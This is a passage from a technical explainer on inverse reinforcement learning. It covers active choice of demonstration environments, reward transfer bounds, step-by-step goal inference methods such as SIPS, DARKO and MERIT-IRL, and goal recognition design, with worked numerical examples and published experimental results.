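where ρ² is proportional to 1/m, up to logarithmic factors. The true θ therefore lies in an ellipsoid around the estimate, which is narrow in directions where the learner has collected much information and wide where it has collected little.

A small error in θ causes a regret of about uᵀM_P u in environment P. The regret depends on the square of the error because the learner's policy is already optimal for a nearby reward. Combining this with the ellipsoid gives

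regret in P ≤ g(P) × ρ²

g(P) = largest value of vᵀM_P v / vᵀMv over all directions v

Villin and colleagues call g(P) the information gain of P. It compares what P would reveal in some direction with what the learner has already collected there. The gain also bounds the regret in P, so the guarantee is weakest in the environment with the largest gain.

Suppose there are two unknown weights, and the learner has accumulated M = diag(100, 1), a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. The learner knows the first weight well and the second poorly. One environment would add diag(10, 0) to M, and another would add diag(0, 1). Their gains are 10/100 = 0.1 and 1/1 = 1, so the learner chooses the second environment, even though the first has ten times the curvature. M then becomes diag(100, 2), and the second environment's gain falls to 0.5. After the learner has chosen it nine times in a row, the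 two gains are equal.

This gain is closely related to the expected information gain of the earlier sections, though it is measured differently. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues rank environments by the logarithm of the determinant of M + M_P, which accounts for all directions instead of only the least-known one. If the learner's beliefs formed a normal distribution whose width matched the ellipsoid, this would give the same ranking as expected information gain, which is 0.07 bits for the first environment in the example and 0.5 bits for the second. In experimental design, choosing observations to maximise such a determinant is called D-optimal design. Choosing them to minimise the largest prediction error is called G-optimal design, which corresponds to making the largest g(P) small.

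### Two phases and the error rate

The learner starts with a warm-up in which it takes the environments in rotation. Once its estimate is good enough to predict the curvatures to within a constant factor, it switches to choosing the environment with the largest estimated gain. If the warm-up takes up at most half of the rounds, the worst regret over the set is at most on the order of

d* × d_U / (nm)

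up to logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions of θ that the environments can identify between them. The effective dimension d* measures how noisy the demonstrations are compared with the information they carry. It equals λd_U if the dynamics are deterministic, and can be larger if they are random.

This rate does not depend on the number of environments, so adding environments that repeat the same information does not change it. Each round multiplies the determinant of M over the identifiable directions by at least 1 + g, where g is the gain of the chosen environment. But the curvature in any direction grows at most in proportion to the number of rounds k, so the logarithm of the determinant grows by at most about d_U log k. The gains of the chosen environments must therefore shrink to about d_U log k / k on average. The other environments' gains must shrink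 too, because each was smaller than the chosen environment's gain when the learner made its choice, up to the error in the estimates, and more data never increases an environment's gain.

For a learner that cycles through the environments, the same analysis gives a bound of d* × |P| / (nm) when only one environment is informative, where |P| is the number of environments. With 1,000 environments and ten identifiable directions, the active learner's bound is 100 times smaller. With fewer environments than identifiable directions, the bound for cycling is smaller.

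The bound is about the same for ten trajectories in one environment as for one trajectory in each of ten rounds, as long as m is at most d*H²/λ. For deterministic dynamics with 99 identifiable directions and 100 steps, that limit is 990,000 trajectories. If changing the setup is expensive, a laboratory can collect large batches of trajectories in each environment, provided it still runs enough rounds.

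### Transfer to environments outside the set

For an environment that was not available for demonstrations, the bound has a second term, a bias proportional to the new environment's curvature in directions that none of the available ones could identify. If all the available environments had diag(10, 0) and the new one had diag(0, 1), the machine's behaviour in the new one would depend entirely on a weight it had learned nothing about. Only a more varied set of environments can reduce this bias, however many demonstrations the machine is given.

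Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how varied the environments need to be and showed that Rolland and colleagues' rank condition cannot guarantee transfer when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. In their counterexample there are two rooms, and the expert likes one of them. The expert's actions don't affect which room comes next in the first environment and hardly affect it in the second. The expert therefore acts almost as it would if it disliked that room, so a learner could infer the exact opposite of the true reward with little sign of an error. In a third environment, the expert can leave the room it likes at any time and always returns one step later. With λ = 1, a machine with the opposite reward leaves that room 64% of the time, compared with 34% for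 the expert.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. For each environment, the potential shapings form a flat subspace of reward functions that the learner cannot tell apart. The subspaces of two environments always share the direction that adds a constant to every reward, so the first principal angle between them is zero. The second principal angle is the smallest angle between the remaining directions. If it is θ₂, and both experts' behaviour is within ε of optimal for the learned reward, the regret in any environment at all is at most a constant times

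ε / sin²(θ₂/2)

With finite data, each environment narrows the reward down to a band around its subspace. Two bands that cross at a small angle overlap in a long, thin diamond, so the learned reward may lie far from the true one.

In the earlier example with the floors, θ₂ is zero between the level and sloping floors. It is 18° between the level and slippery floors, so dividing by sin²(θ₂/2) multiplies ε by about 40. It is 0.4° between the level floor and the one with almost the same probabilities, and the factor is about 80,000. The two factors have a similar ratio to the numbers of observations the learner needed in that example, 30 and 50,000.

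For a learner with only one environment, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a local guarantee in which the error grows with the square of the sine of the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. So a single training environment should resemble the one where the machine will act, but two training environments should differ a lot from each other. In a windy grid with two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle between the experts' environments and made the learned reward transfer better.

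Their bound for the standard entropy contains a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, when the discount factor is 0.9 and rewards are no larger than the entropy weight. The number of demonstrations required also grows as 1/ε², so halving the guaranteed regret takes four times as many. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by the same two researchers, improves this rate for a single fixed environment, where doubling the data halves both the squared error in θ and the excess divergence between the learner's and the expert's trajectories. It also proves that no method can achieve a better rate for the error in θ when the dynamics are deterministic. Villin and colleagues, who include Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, extend the analysis to environments that the learner chooses as it goes.

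### Ten random environments

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on sets of ten deterministic environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner saw one trajectory of 100 steps per round, for 100 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 seeds. An evolutionary search produced four kinds of set:

- equivalent environments, where a reward learned in one works in all the others,
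- similar environments, where it works consistently well,
- uniformly diverse environments, where it transfers equally poorly between all pairs, and
- arbitrarily diverse environments, where some pairs are much more alike than others.

When the environments were equivalent, it made no difference which ones the learner chose, and copying the expert worked about as well as learning the reward. In uniformly diverse sets, the active learner chose each environment about equally often, as a learner using rotation would. It gained the most in arbitrarily diverse sets, where it concentrated on the environments that resembled many others and on the most isolated one.

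The uniformly diverse and arbitrarily diverse sets differ more than their names suggest. The search aimed for a second principal angle of 45° in the uniformly diverse sets but reached only about 2° on average, compared with 33° in the arbitrarily diverse sets. The smaller benefit of choosing environments from the uniformly diverse sets may therefore reflect their lack of variety as well as their even spread.

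The researchers then used 1,000 new environments with random dynamics to test what each method had learned. The table gives the worst regret, multiplied by 100, with standard errors. The two-phase learner used a third of its rounds for the warm-up, and the "active only" learner had no warm-up.

| Method | Trained on uniformly diverse sets | Trained on arbitrarily diverse sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active only | 2.86 ± 0.02 | 12.63 ± 0.14 |
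| Two-phase | 2.93 ± 0.02 | 13.63 ± 0.15 |
| Environment design (ED) | 3.32 ± 0.02 | 16.52 ± 0.22 |
| Rotation | 3.15 ± 0.02 | 19.59 ± 0.19 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 ± 0.16 | 24.36 ± 0.09 |
| GAIL | 26.62 ± 0.37 | 96.06 ± 0.42 |
| Behavioural cloning | 15.05 ± 0.18 | 20.01 ± 0.10 |
| RIME | 4.91 ± 0.03 | 24.47 ± 0.34 |

After training on arbitrarily diverse sets, the active learner had a worst regret 36% lower than rotation and 24% lower than ED, which chooses environments by regret. After training on uniformly diverse sets, how the environments were chosen mattered much less than having several of them. A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a policy copied from one, so inferring a reward worked better than copying a policy only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

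The theorem does not explain these improvements. With ten environments and 100 unknown rewards, there were probably more identifiable directions than environments, in which case the theoretical bound for rotation would be the better one. The theorem covers three criteria for combining the gains in different directions, but the results depend on which one the learner uses. After training on arbitrarily diverse sets, ranking environments by the single largest gain, as in the main statement of the theorem, led to a worst regret of 15.23 on the new environments. Using the determinant led to 12.63, and using the sum of the gains over all directions led to 12.40.

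### A hundred mazes

The second test used sets of 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid. The expert could earn a reward by waiting on any of three goal squares. The mazes ranged from nearly empty grids to ones that required long detours, and in about a third of them walls cut off all three goals.

The active learner without a warm-up needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case regret that rotation reached with 100. The two-phase learner caught up with the one without a warm-up after about 60 trajectories. Choosing environments also helped in sets of five and 20 mazes.

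Villin and colleagues also tried choosing all the environments in advance, using the curvature for an expert who acts at random. This did nearly as well as the adaptive method in the random environments but worse than rotation in the mazes. An expert in a maze walks straight to a goal, so curvatures predicted from random actions can be badly wrong.

### Why unsolvable mazes were informative

The active learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had presented avoiding such mazes as an advantage of the regret score.

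However, the learner in the new experiment is not told that only three squares matter, so it has to estimate 245 rewards, one for each action in each square. In an open maze with no reachable goal, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is better than another. The expert had λ = 0.05 in these experiments, so if waiting on some ordinary square were worth 0.1, it would wait there on at least 65% of its visits instead of 20%. In a solvable maze, the expert would head for a goal and might never visit that square.

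The variance formula leads to the same conclusion. Wandering trajectories differ widely in how much time they spend in each square, so the curvature is high in many directions. Trajectories that all end on the same goal differ much less. An unsolvable maze reveals little if walls enclose the expert in a small area, because the curvature is zero for squares the expert can't reach.

The two views rest on different assumptions about the expert and about what the learner already knows. A perfect expert with nothing to gain may do anything, so its behaviour in an unsolvable maze is weak evidence. A learner that already knows where the goals could be learns little from seeing that the other squares are worthless. The new result depends heavily on the entropy-regularised model. A real person who finds every goal blocked might stop, and a learner with this model would conclude that the person likes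 the square where they stopped.

### The warm-up in theory and in practice

The guarantee applies only after the warm-up, and the learner cannot compute how long that has to be, because the answer depends on the true θ. Villin and colleagues derive a version that does not, but it contains the factor e^(RB), where B is the largest possible length of θ and

R = H(H + 1) × (largest length of a feature vector) / λ

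In their experiments, R is 100 × 101 / 0.05 = 202,000 and B is 1, which makes the computable bound useless.

Even the bound that uses the true θ is far from practical. The curvatures at two reward functions can differ by a factor of up to e^(R × distance), so the proof requires an estimate within 1/202,000 of the true θ in the identifiable directions. In the first experiment, where the learner had 100 rounds, a 90% guarantee would need more than two billion rounds of warm-up, even if every round provided as much information as the theory allows. This figure assumes that only an added constant is unidentifiable.

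Villin and colleagues therefore tuned the length of the warm-up and found that the best length was zero, a case the theorem does not cover. In arbitrarily diverse sets, spending a third of the rounds on the warm-up raised the final regret on the training environments by about 15%, and using rotation throughout roughly tripled it. They suggest that a warm-up may be unnecessary because an active learner naturally starts with environments that cover new directions.

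### Known noise and small problems

The learner also needs to know the noise level λ. If the true λ is 10% lower than the learner assumes, the expert's behaviour fits a reward function that is about 11% too large. Villin and colleagues show that the resulting extra regret grows with the square of the relative error and does not shrink with more data. But their proof again requires the error in θ to be below 1/R. In the experiments, for a θ of length 1, this limits the error in λ to about 0.0005%. The theory does not cover perfect experts, because R grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

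All the experts in the experiments were simulated with exactly the noise that the learner assumed, and the largest problem had 49 squares. Choosing an environment adds little computation, since the learner reuses policies it computed while estimating the reward. Most of the computation goes into that estimation, because each time the learner adjusts θ, it has to solve a planning problem for every environment it has used. For larger problems, Villin and colleagues propose learning the features with a neural network and computing the curvature only for its last layer, but they have not yet tested this.

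## Updating beliefs step by step as behaviour unfolds

Villin and colleagues' learner revises its estimate once per round, after the expert has finished. An incremental learner updates its beliefs after every action, but how soon those beliefs become useful depends on the environment.

### Two goals and one corridor

An expert is walking to room A or room B, and the learner considers the two equally likely. Both routes follow the same corridor for six steps to a junction, and each room lies four steps beyond it. Bayes' theorem is simplest here in terms of odds:

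odds of A after an action = odds of A before it × Pr(action | A) / Pr(action | B)

In the corridor, an expert heading to A is as likely to step forward as one heading to B. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay even no matter how many steps the learner sees. Beyond the junction, suppose the expert steps towards the room they want with probability 90% and the other way with probability 10%. Each step towards A then multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine.

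| Steps seen | Odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 9 to 1 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 |
| 9 | 729 to 1 | 0.9986 |

The learner starts with one bit of uncertainty. The seventh step removes 0.53 bits and the eighth another 0.37. A step back towards the junction would divide the odds by nine, cancelling the effect of one step forward.

### How people judge an unfinished path

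People watching someone else move seem to reason much the same way. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 participants animations of an "alien" moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused before the alien reached a goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations differed in the alien's path, when they paused, the position of one goal and whether the wall in the middle of the maze had a gap.

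The researchers compared the ratings with four Bayesian models, all assuming the alien was Boltzmann-rational. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw more of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point.

| What the model assumes | Correlation with judgements during the walk | Correlation with judgements in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
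| A fixed goal, possibly with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| A goal that occasionally changes | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Only the latest movement matters | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model that best matched the judgements during the walk used a 25% chance of a change of goal after each action. A learner that assumed this in the corridor example would shift a quarter of each room's probability to the other room between steps. After two steps towards A, its belief in A would be 0.955, compared with 0.988 for a learner that assumed a fixed goal. One step back would then lower its belief to 0.23, and the fixed-goal learner's to 0.9.

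A model that used only the latest movement predicted participants' ratings almost as well as the best model, because most paths pointed to the same goal throughout. The two models' predictions differed in a small group of animations where the latest steps suited goals A and B equally but the earlier path favoured A. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B in these animations, so they were evidently taking the earlier path into account.

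What an observer can infer from a step depends on the environment. With a solid wall, the shortest routes to A and B both went around it, and participants rated the two goals about equally likely until the alien had passed the wall and turned. With a gap in the wall, an alien heading for B could have taken a shortcut. When it walked around the wall anyway, participants considered B much less likely well before the turn, although the alien's movements were the same as with the solid wall.

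### Experts who plan only a little way ahead

The Boltzmann formula treats every bad action as a momentary slip, but many real mistakes come from poor planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze in which a character who wants a blue gem uses up a key to get closer to it, when it should first have collected two other keys. The character can then never reach the gem, but an observer can still tell what it wanted.

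Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the expert as a planner with limited patience. The expert searches for a route to the goal, gives up after exploring a random number of states, and follows a partial plan to the most promising state found. It plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When the expert moves, the learner

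1. extends the plans that do not yet cover the new situation,
2. gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move, and
3. drops weak hypotheses in favour of strong ones when a few hold most of the weight.

An optional further step brings back discarded goals that have become plausible again. The learner plans only as far as the expert has got, so unlike Bayesian IRL, it doesn't compute a full policy for every goal before the first observation.

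The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the trajectory, and its average computing time per step, including preparation. The "informed" version of Bayesian IRL was given advance knowledge of which states the agents would visit, which would be impossible in real use.

| Problem | Goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Informed IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
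| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

In the second and fourth problems, ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing because its value calculations had not converged. In the taxi problem, which has only 125 states, it was faster and more accurate than SIPS. SIPS is therefore most useful when a problem is too large to solve in advance. SIPS also recognised goals early. A quarter of the way through, it ranked the true goal first more often than the informed version did in every problem except the server attacks.

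The imperfect trajectories in these tests came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes, which favoured it. With trajectories from five real people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% of the time in the block problem. In simulations, its accuracy in the block problem fell to 43% when the agents judged their distance from the goal more crudely than SIPS assumed.

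In a pilot study, eight people judged ten trajectories in the gem mazes. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of informed IRL. In one trajectory, the character turned back for a second key, and both the people and SIPS switched from favouring the yellow gem to favouring the blue one. Informed IRL continued to favour yellow, because the Boltzmann formula gives a fairly high probability to undoing one's own earlier steps.

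### Choosing from a list or learning a reward function

Baker and colleagues and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues both give the learner a list of possible goals. This makes updating easy, because the learner only has to revise a few probabilities. But these probabilities always add up to one, so if the expert's real goal is missing from the list, the learner can become confident in whichever listed goal fits the behaviour best, even if it fits poorly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge the finite list as a limitation, since people can pursue endlessly many goals.

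A reward function also contains information that a list of goals leaves out, such as how much reaching the room is worth, and corridor steps can be informative about that. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 can only step forward or back, and the room is worth either 10 or 1 to them. One step before the junction, the expert moves forward with probability 75% if the room is worth 10 and 53% if it is worth 1. A step forward therefore favours the higher value by a factor of 1.43, although it still does not help tell room A from room B.

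### A reward learned from a camera on a hat

One trajectory rarely determines a whole reward function, so many learners combine evidence from demonstrations that arrive over days or weeks. They can carry forward a summary of the evidence so far instead of storing every demonstration and rerunning IRL on all of them after each new one, which would take more and more computation.

Rhinehart and Kitani (2016), in *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied step-by-step updating to video from hat-mounted cameras worn by people at home, in an office or in a laboratory. Their system, DARKO, starts without a map or a list of goals. It adds places and movements to a map as the wearer walks around and treats every place where the wearer stops as a goal.

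Between stops, DARKO keeps the map, the goals found so far and a vector θ of reward weights for features such as the wearer's position and the objects they hold. Each stop ends an episode, and the learner then makes one adjustment:

θ ← θ + step size × (observed feature totals − feature totals predicted under θ)

If θ becomes longer than a limit B, the learner shortens it to B. Rhinehart and Kitani prove that the online regret after t episodes is below 2B√(2td), where d is the number of features and the loss measures how badly θ predicts the wearer's actions. The average regret per episode therefore approaches zero, but slowly. The 19 objects and 17 types of room in their data imply about 77 features. With B = 1, the bound after 40 episodes, roughly the number in each environment, is 3.9 per episode. This is the difference in loss between predicting an action with certainty and giving it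 a probability of 2%, so the bound is too loose to be informative for so few episodes. The measured average regret did approach zero.

During an episode, the learner leaves θ alone and updates only the probabilities of the goals:

Pr(g | path so far) ∝ Pr(g) × exp(V_g(current state) − V_g(starting state))

Here V_g is the value of a state for someone heading to goal g. The formula follows from the entropy-regularised model with λ = 1, deterministic dynamics and no discounting. As with potential shaping, all the values along a path cancel except the first and last, and the rewards on the way are the same for every goal. A goal becomes more likely if the wearer's progress has raised its value more than the values of the other goals. In the corridor, the values of both rooms rise equally, so the probabilities do not change.

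Averaged over the five environments, DARKO gave the true goal a probability of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for logistic regression, the best alternative, and 0.15 for guessing evenly among the known goals. DARKO's figure rose to 0.76 when hand-made labels replaced the automatic detection of stops and actions, so errors in recognising what the wearer was doing mattered more than the choice of forecasting method. The wearers followed scripts they had helped to write, which may have made them more predictable than people usually are. DARKO also cannot forecast a goal until the wearer has stopped there once.

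### Guards who walk out of sight

*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) considers a robot that has to reach a spot in a hallway without being seen by two patrolling guards. The robot first watches the guards from a place where it can see only part of their route, and infers their reward functions to predict where they will go.

Arora and colleagues define incremental IRL as a series of sessions, each of which revises the previous estimate using new demonstrations. A session can be as short as a single action, as in a 2010 method by Jin and colleagues that they fit into this framework. After each action, the learner adjusts the reward according to how much worse that action looked than the predicted best one.

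Their own method works with whole trajectories. It stores the number n of trajectories seen so far, the average f of their feature totals, and the latest weights θ. When m new trajectories arrive with an average of f_new, the update is

f ← (n × f + m × f_new) / (n + m)

The robot fills in the parts of a trajectory it could not see by averaging over the ways the guard might have moved, weighted by their probability under θ. It then finds new weights whose predicted totals match f, and repeats both steps until the weights converge. The robot can discard old trajectories, but it then cannot correct the guesses it made about their hidden parts when θ was still poor.

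Arora and colleagues prove that the demonstrations never become less likely from one session to the next, provided that the old data far outweigh the new. When nothing is hidden, the log-likelihood under the learned weights is also within ε of that under the true weights with a probability of at least

1 − 2K exp(−nε²(1 − γ)² / (2K²))

where K is the number of features. Hidden parts add further error terms. With six features, as in the patrol, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a guarantee of 90% would take about 3.4 million trajectories. Even then, it would concern only how well the reward explains the behaviour, and other reward functions might explain it equally well.

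In simulations, the incremental method was eventually as accurate as a batch method that processed all the demonstrations at once, and up to four times faster. With a full view of the guards, the robot reached its goal unseen in about 65% of runs using the incremental method and at most 40% using the batch method. Arora and colleagues attribute much of the difference to runs in which the batch method ran out of time. This happened in over half of the runs with a poor view but only 10% with a full view, so it cannot explain the whole gap, and they acknowledge that other factors contributed. In a later version, *I2RL*, Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2021) report that the method also did better than an online imitation method in tests that included physical robots.

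### Reward functions without a simple form

The guarantees for DARKO and the patrol robot require a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (Liu and Zhu, 2023) allows more complicated reward functions, such as neural networks. It studies a group of learners who watch a cooperating team of experts. Each learner sees different demonstrations and keeps them private.

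Each learner stores its reward parameters, weights for constraints such as avoiding collisions, and a window of recent demonstrations. When a new demonstration arrives, the learner averages its parameters with those of its neighbours, then takes one gradient step on the reward and one on the constraints. An earlier method had to solve fully for the reward before each constraint update, which could take longer than the time between demonstrations. The new method still has to find a policy for the current parameters in every round, which can also be slow.

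With a neural network, the loss can have many local minima, so comparing the learner with the best parameters in hindsight is too demanding. Liu and Zhu instead bound the local regret, which is the squared slope of the average loss over the recent demonstrations. A slope of zero means no small change would noticeably improve the fit, although distant parameters might fit far better. With the best choice of step sizes, the average local regret over N rounds falls almost as fast as 1/√N, and the learners' parameters converge to the same values. The result is stronger for linear rewards, where the gap between the average reward of the learners' policies and that of the experts shrinks to zero.

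These learners still wait for complete demonstrations. Liu and Zhu (2024) remove this restriction in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by learning a reward function from a single unfinished trajectory. But faster updating does not help a learner tell whether the expert is heading for room A or room B while the expert is still in the corridor, which would require changing the building.

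### Moving the junction

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, look for changes to an environment that make experts reveal their goals as early as possible. They minimise the environment's worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), the largest number of steps an expert can take while still on a shortest path to at least two different goals. The definition assumes a perfect expert, deterministic dynamics and an observer who sees every action.

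In the corridor example, the shortest routes to A and B share six steps, so the wcd is 6. If a builder moves the junction to two steps from the start and extends each branch to eight steps, both rooms are still ten steps away, but the wcd falls to 2.

| | Junction after six steps | Junction after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case distinctiveness | 6 | 2 |
| Steps left once a perfect expert has revealed the goal | 3 | 7 |
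| Belief in A after three steps by the noisy expert towards A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Belief in A after four such steps | 0.5 | 0.988 |

A perfect expert's whole trajectory gives the learner exactly one bit about the goal in either building, so an active learner that ranks environments by the expected information gain of whole demonstrations would rank the two equally. If it counts only the first four steps, the old building yields zero bits and the new one yields one. The wcd here is the length of the longest opening stretch that yields no information. A learner that must act before the expert reaches the goal can still use expected information gain as its acquisition function, as long as it counts only the steps it will see in time.

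Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic flights and one for international. Each gate is six steps from the entrance, four ahead and two to the side. A passenger can walk straight ahead for four steps before having to turn, so the wcd is 4. One barrier in front of the entrance forces passengers to turn at once, which reduces the wcd to 0 without making either route longer.

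The worst case can be much worse than the average. If the hall is open and a passenger is equally likely to take any of the 15 shortest paths to a gate, they walk an average of only 1.3 steps before turning, and just one of those paths has them walk all four steps first. The barrier is therefore most useful when passengers tend to walk straight ahead or want to hide where they are going.

To compute the wcd for two goals, Keren and colleagues imagine two travellers who start together and each need to reach a different goal. A planning program minimises the total number of steps they take, with a small discount for each step they take together, which keeps them together as long as possible. The discounts must add up to less than one step, so that neither traveller gains by making a detour. In the airport, a discount below 1/6 of a step is enough. The wcd is the number of steps the travellers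 take before they separate. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and takes the largest result.

To reduce the wcd, the researchers search for actions they can forbid without lengthening the shortest route to any goal. They need to consider only actions on the paths that currently produce the worst case, since forbidding anything else would leave that case in place. On standard planning problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each, the search found an improvement in 47% of the problems in one navigation domain, 21% in another, 14% in logistics and 9% in stacking blocks. The improvement averaged about 3.4 steps in the first three domains. Goals could therefore sometimes be recognised earlier without making the shortest routes longer, but for most problems the search found no such improvement in time.

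A designer can change an environment by adding options as well as by forbidding actions. The gap in Baker and colleagues' wall added an option, which made the shortest routes to A and B diverge much earlier. An expert reveals something by either taking or ignoring a shortcut, so a designer who can only put up barriers would miss this source of information.

Later work relaxes each of the original assumptions. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, by Keren and colleagues, covers some kinds of suboptimal behaviour. In *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions*, the observer misses some actions, and the designer can improve recognition by placing sensors. *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017) deals with actions whose outcomes are uncertain. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using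 Machine Learning* (2024) starts from a model of how people actually behave, for example one where their discounting changes over time. The method predicts the path a person would take to each goal and counts the opening steps that all these paths share.

With a noisy expert, even a step past the junction does not rule out either room, so the designer has to decide how confident the learner must be before it acts. If the threshold is a belief of 0.95 and the expert walks directly to A, the learner reaches it after eight steps in the original building and four in the new one.

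## Learning a reward from one unfinished trajectory: MERIT-IRL, 2024

A learner choosing among a few possible goals can update its beliefs before the expert finishes. Learning a whole reward function from an unfinished trajectory is harder, because the learner must estimate many unknown parameters from a few actions. Liu and Zhu call this problem in-trajectory learning, and their method is MERIT-IRL (meta-regularised in-trajectory IRL). The learner observes a single trajectory, one state-action pair at a time, and after each pair it updates both a reward function and a policy for that reward.

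One motivating case for MERIT-IRL is a gunman moving through a building. Rescuers need the best current guess about where the gunman is heading and cannot wait for the trajectory to end. Another is a firm that wants to learn a customer's investment preferences from daily trades before a competitor does.

### Two nested problems

Let θ be the parameters of the reward function r_θ, which in the experiments are the weights of a small neural network. The inner problem is to find the policy π_θ that maximises discounted reward plus entropy, so the learner models the expert as entropy-regularised with λ = 1. The outer problem is to choose θ so that π_θ makes the expert's actions likely. The loss for step t is

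L_t(θ) = γᵗ × [−log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + (κ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²]

The first term is small if the policy gives the expert's action a high probability. The second penalises distance from θ̄, a prior learned from related tasks, and κ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, a neural network could fit a few actions in many different ways.

The factor γᵗ makes later actions count for less. With γ = 0.99, the action at step 400 has 1.8% of the weight of the first. The penalty applies at every step and has the same factor, so the prior keeps its weight relative to the evidence no matter how long the trajectory gets. In Bayesian IRL the prior counts only once, so enough data can outweigh it.

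### Completing the expert's trajectory

A simple way to adjust the reward would be to compare the expert's steps so far with the same number of steps from the learner's policy, and raise the reward for whatever the expert has done more than the learner. Liu and Zhu call this comparison myopic because it treats the latest observed step as the end of the trajectory.

Suppose an expert stands at a fork where one corridor leads to room A and the other to room B. Each room is four steps away, and nobody can turn back. The learner starts with both rooms worth zero, so its policy takes each corridor half the time. The expert then takes one step toward A. Neither the expert nor the learner's simulated walker has reached a room yet, so the simple comparison shows no difference between the rooms, and it won't until the expert arrives. If the corridor to A has a carpet, the learner will meanwhile attribute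 the expert's choice to the carpet alone.

In MERIT-IRL, the learner completes the expert's trajectory by simulating its own policy from the expert's current position. It then compares the result with a full trajectory of its own that starts at the fork. The completed trajectory always ends in room A, while the learner's own ends there half the time. With γ = 0.9, an arrival four steps ahead is discounted to 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so the difference is 0.5 × 0.656 = 0.33. The learner therefore raises the value of A and lowers that of B after a single step.

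This completion follows from the likelihood itself. With deterministic dynamics and λ = 1, the formula of Cao and colleagues becomes

log π(a_i | s_i) = r(s_i, a_i) + γV(s_{i+1}) − V(s_i)

Multiplying each of these equations by γⁱ and adding them up cancels all the values in the middle, as it did for potential shaping. The discounted loss up to step t, leaving out the prior, is then

V(s₀) − [r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + … + γᵗr(s_t, a_t) + γᵗ⁺¹V(s_{t+1})]

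V(s₀) is the expected return of the learner's policy from the initial state. The bracket adds the rewards of the expert's observed steps to the policy's expected return from the expert's current state. Simulating the policy from both states gives an estimate of how these quantities change with θ. If the dynamics are random, the same estimate is correct on average.

### One pass of the algorithm

The learner begins with θ = θ̄. When the expert's action at step t arrives, the learner

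1. computes Q-values for the current reward and the current policy,
2. forms a new policy whose action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q),
3. simulates this policy once from the expert's starting state and once from the expert's latest state and action,
4. computes the gradient g from the two trajectories, and
5. changes θ to θ − α_t g, where the step size α_t shrinks in proportion to 1/√(t + 1).

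The gradient is

g = Σ γⁱ∇r(own step i) − Σ γⁱ∇r(completed step i) + κ × (1 − γᵗ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) × (θ − θ̄)

where ∇r is the slope of the reward in θ. Solving either problem fully could take longer than the expert takes to act again, so the learner makes only one improvement to the policy and one to the reward. The policy therefore lags behind the reward. The shrinking step size slows the reward down so that the policy can catch up.

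### Other ways to handle the unseen future

Liu and Zhu describe MERIT-IRL as the first framework for in-trajectory IRL, but Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) had already recovered reward weights from part of a trajectory in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They assume a perfect expert and smooth, known dynamics. They represent the future by one unknown number per state variable rather than predicting it. Each number measures how the remaining cost would change if that variable were slightly different at the end of the observed segment.

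Each observed step then gives one linear equation per control input. With r features and n state variables, the learner can determine the feature weights up to scale once it has r + n − 1 independent equations. For example, with three features, four state variables and two controls, it needs six equations, so at least three steps. The learner can add equations as steps arrive and check their rank to tell when it has enough. MERIT-IRL has no such test, but it also works with noisy experts and neural-network rewards.

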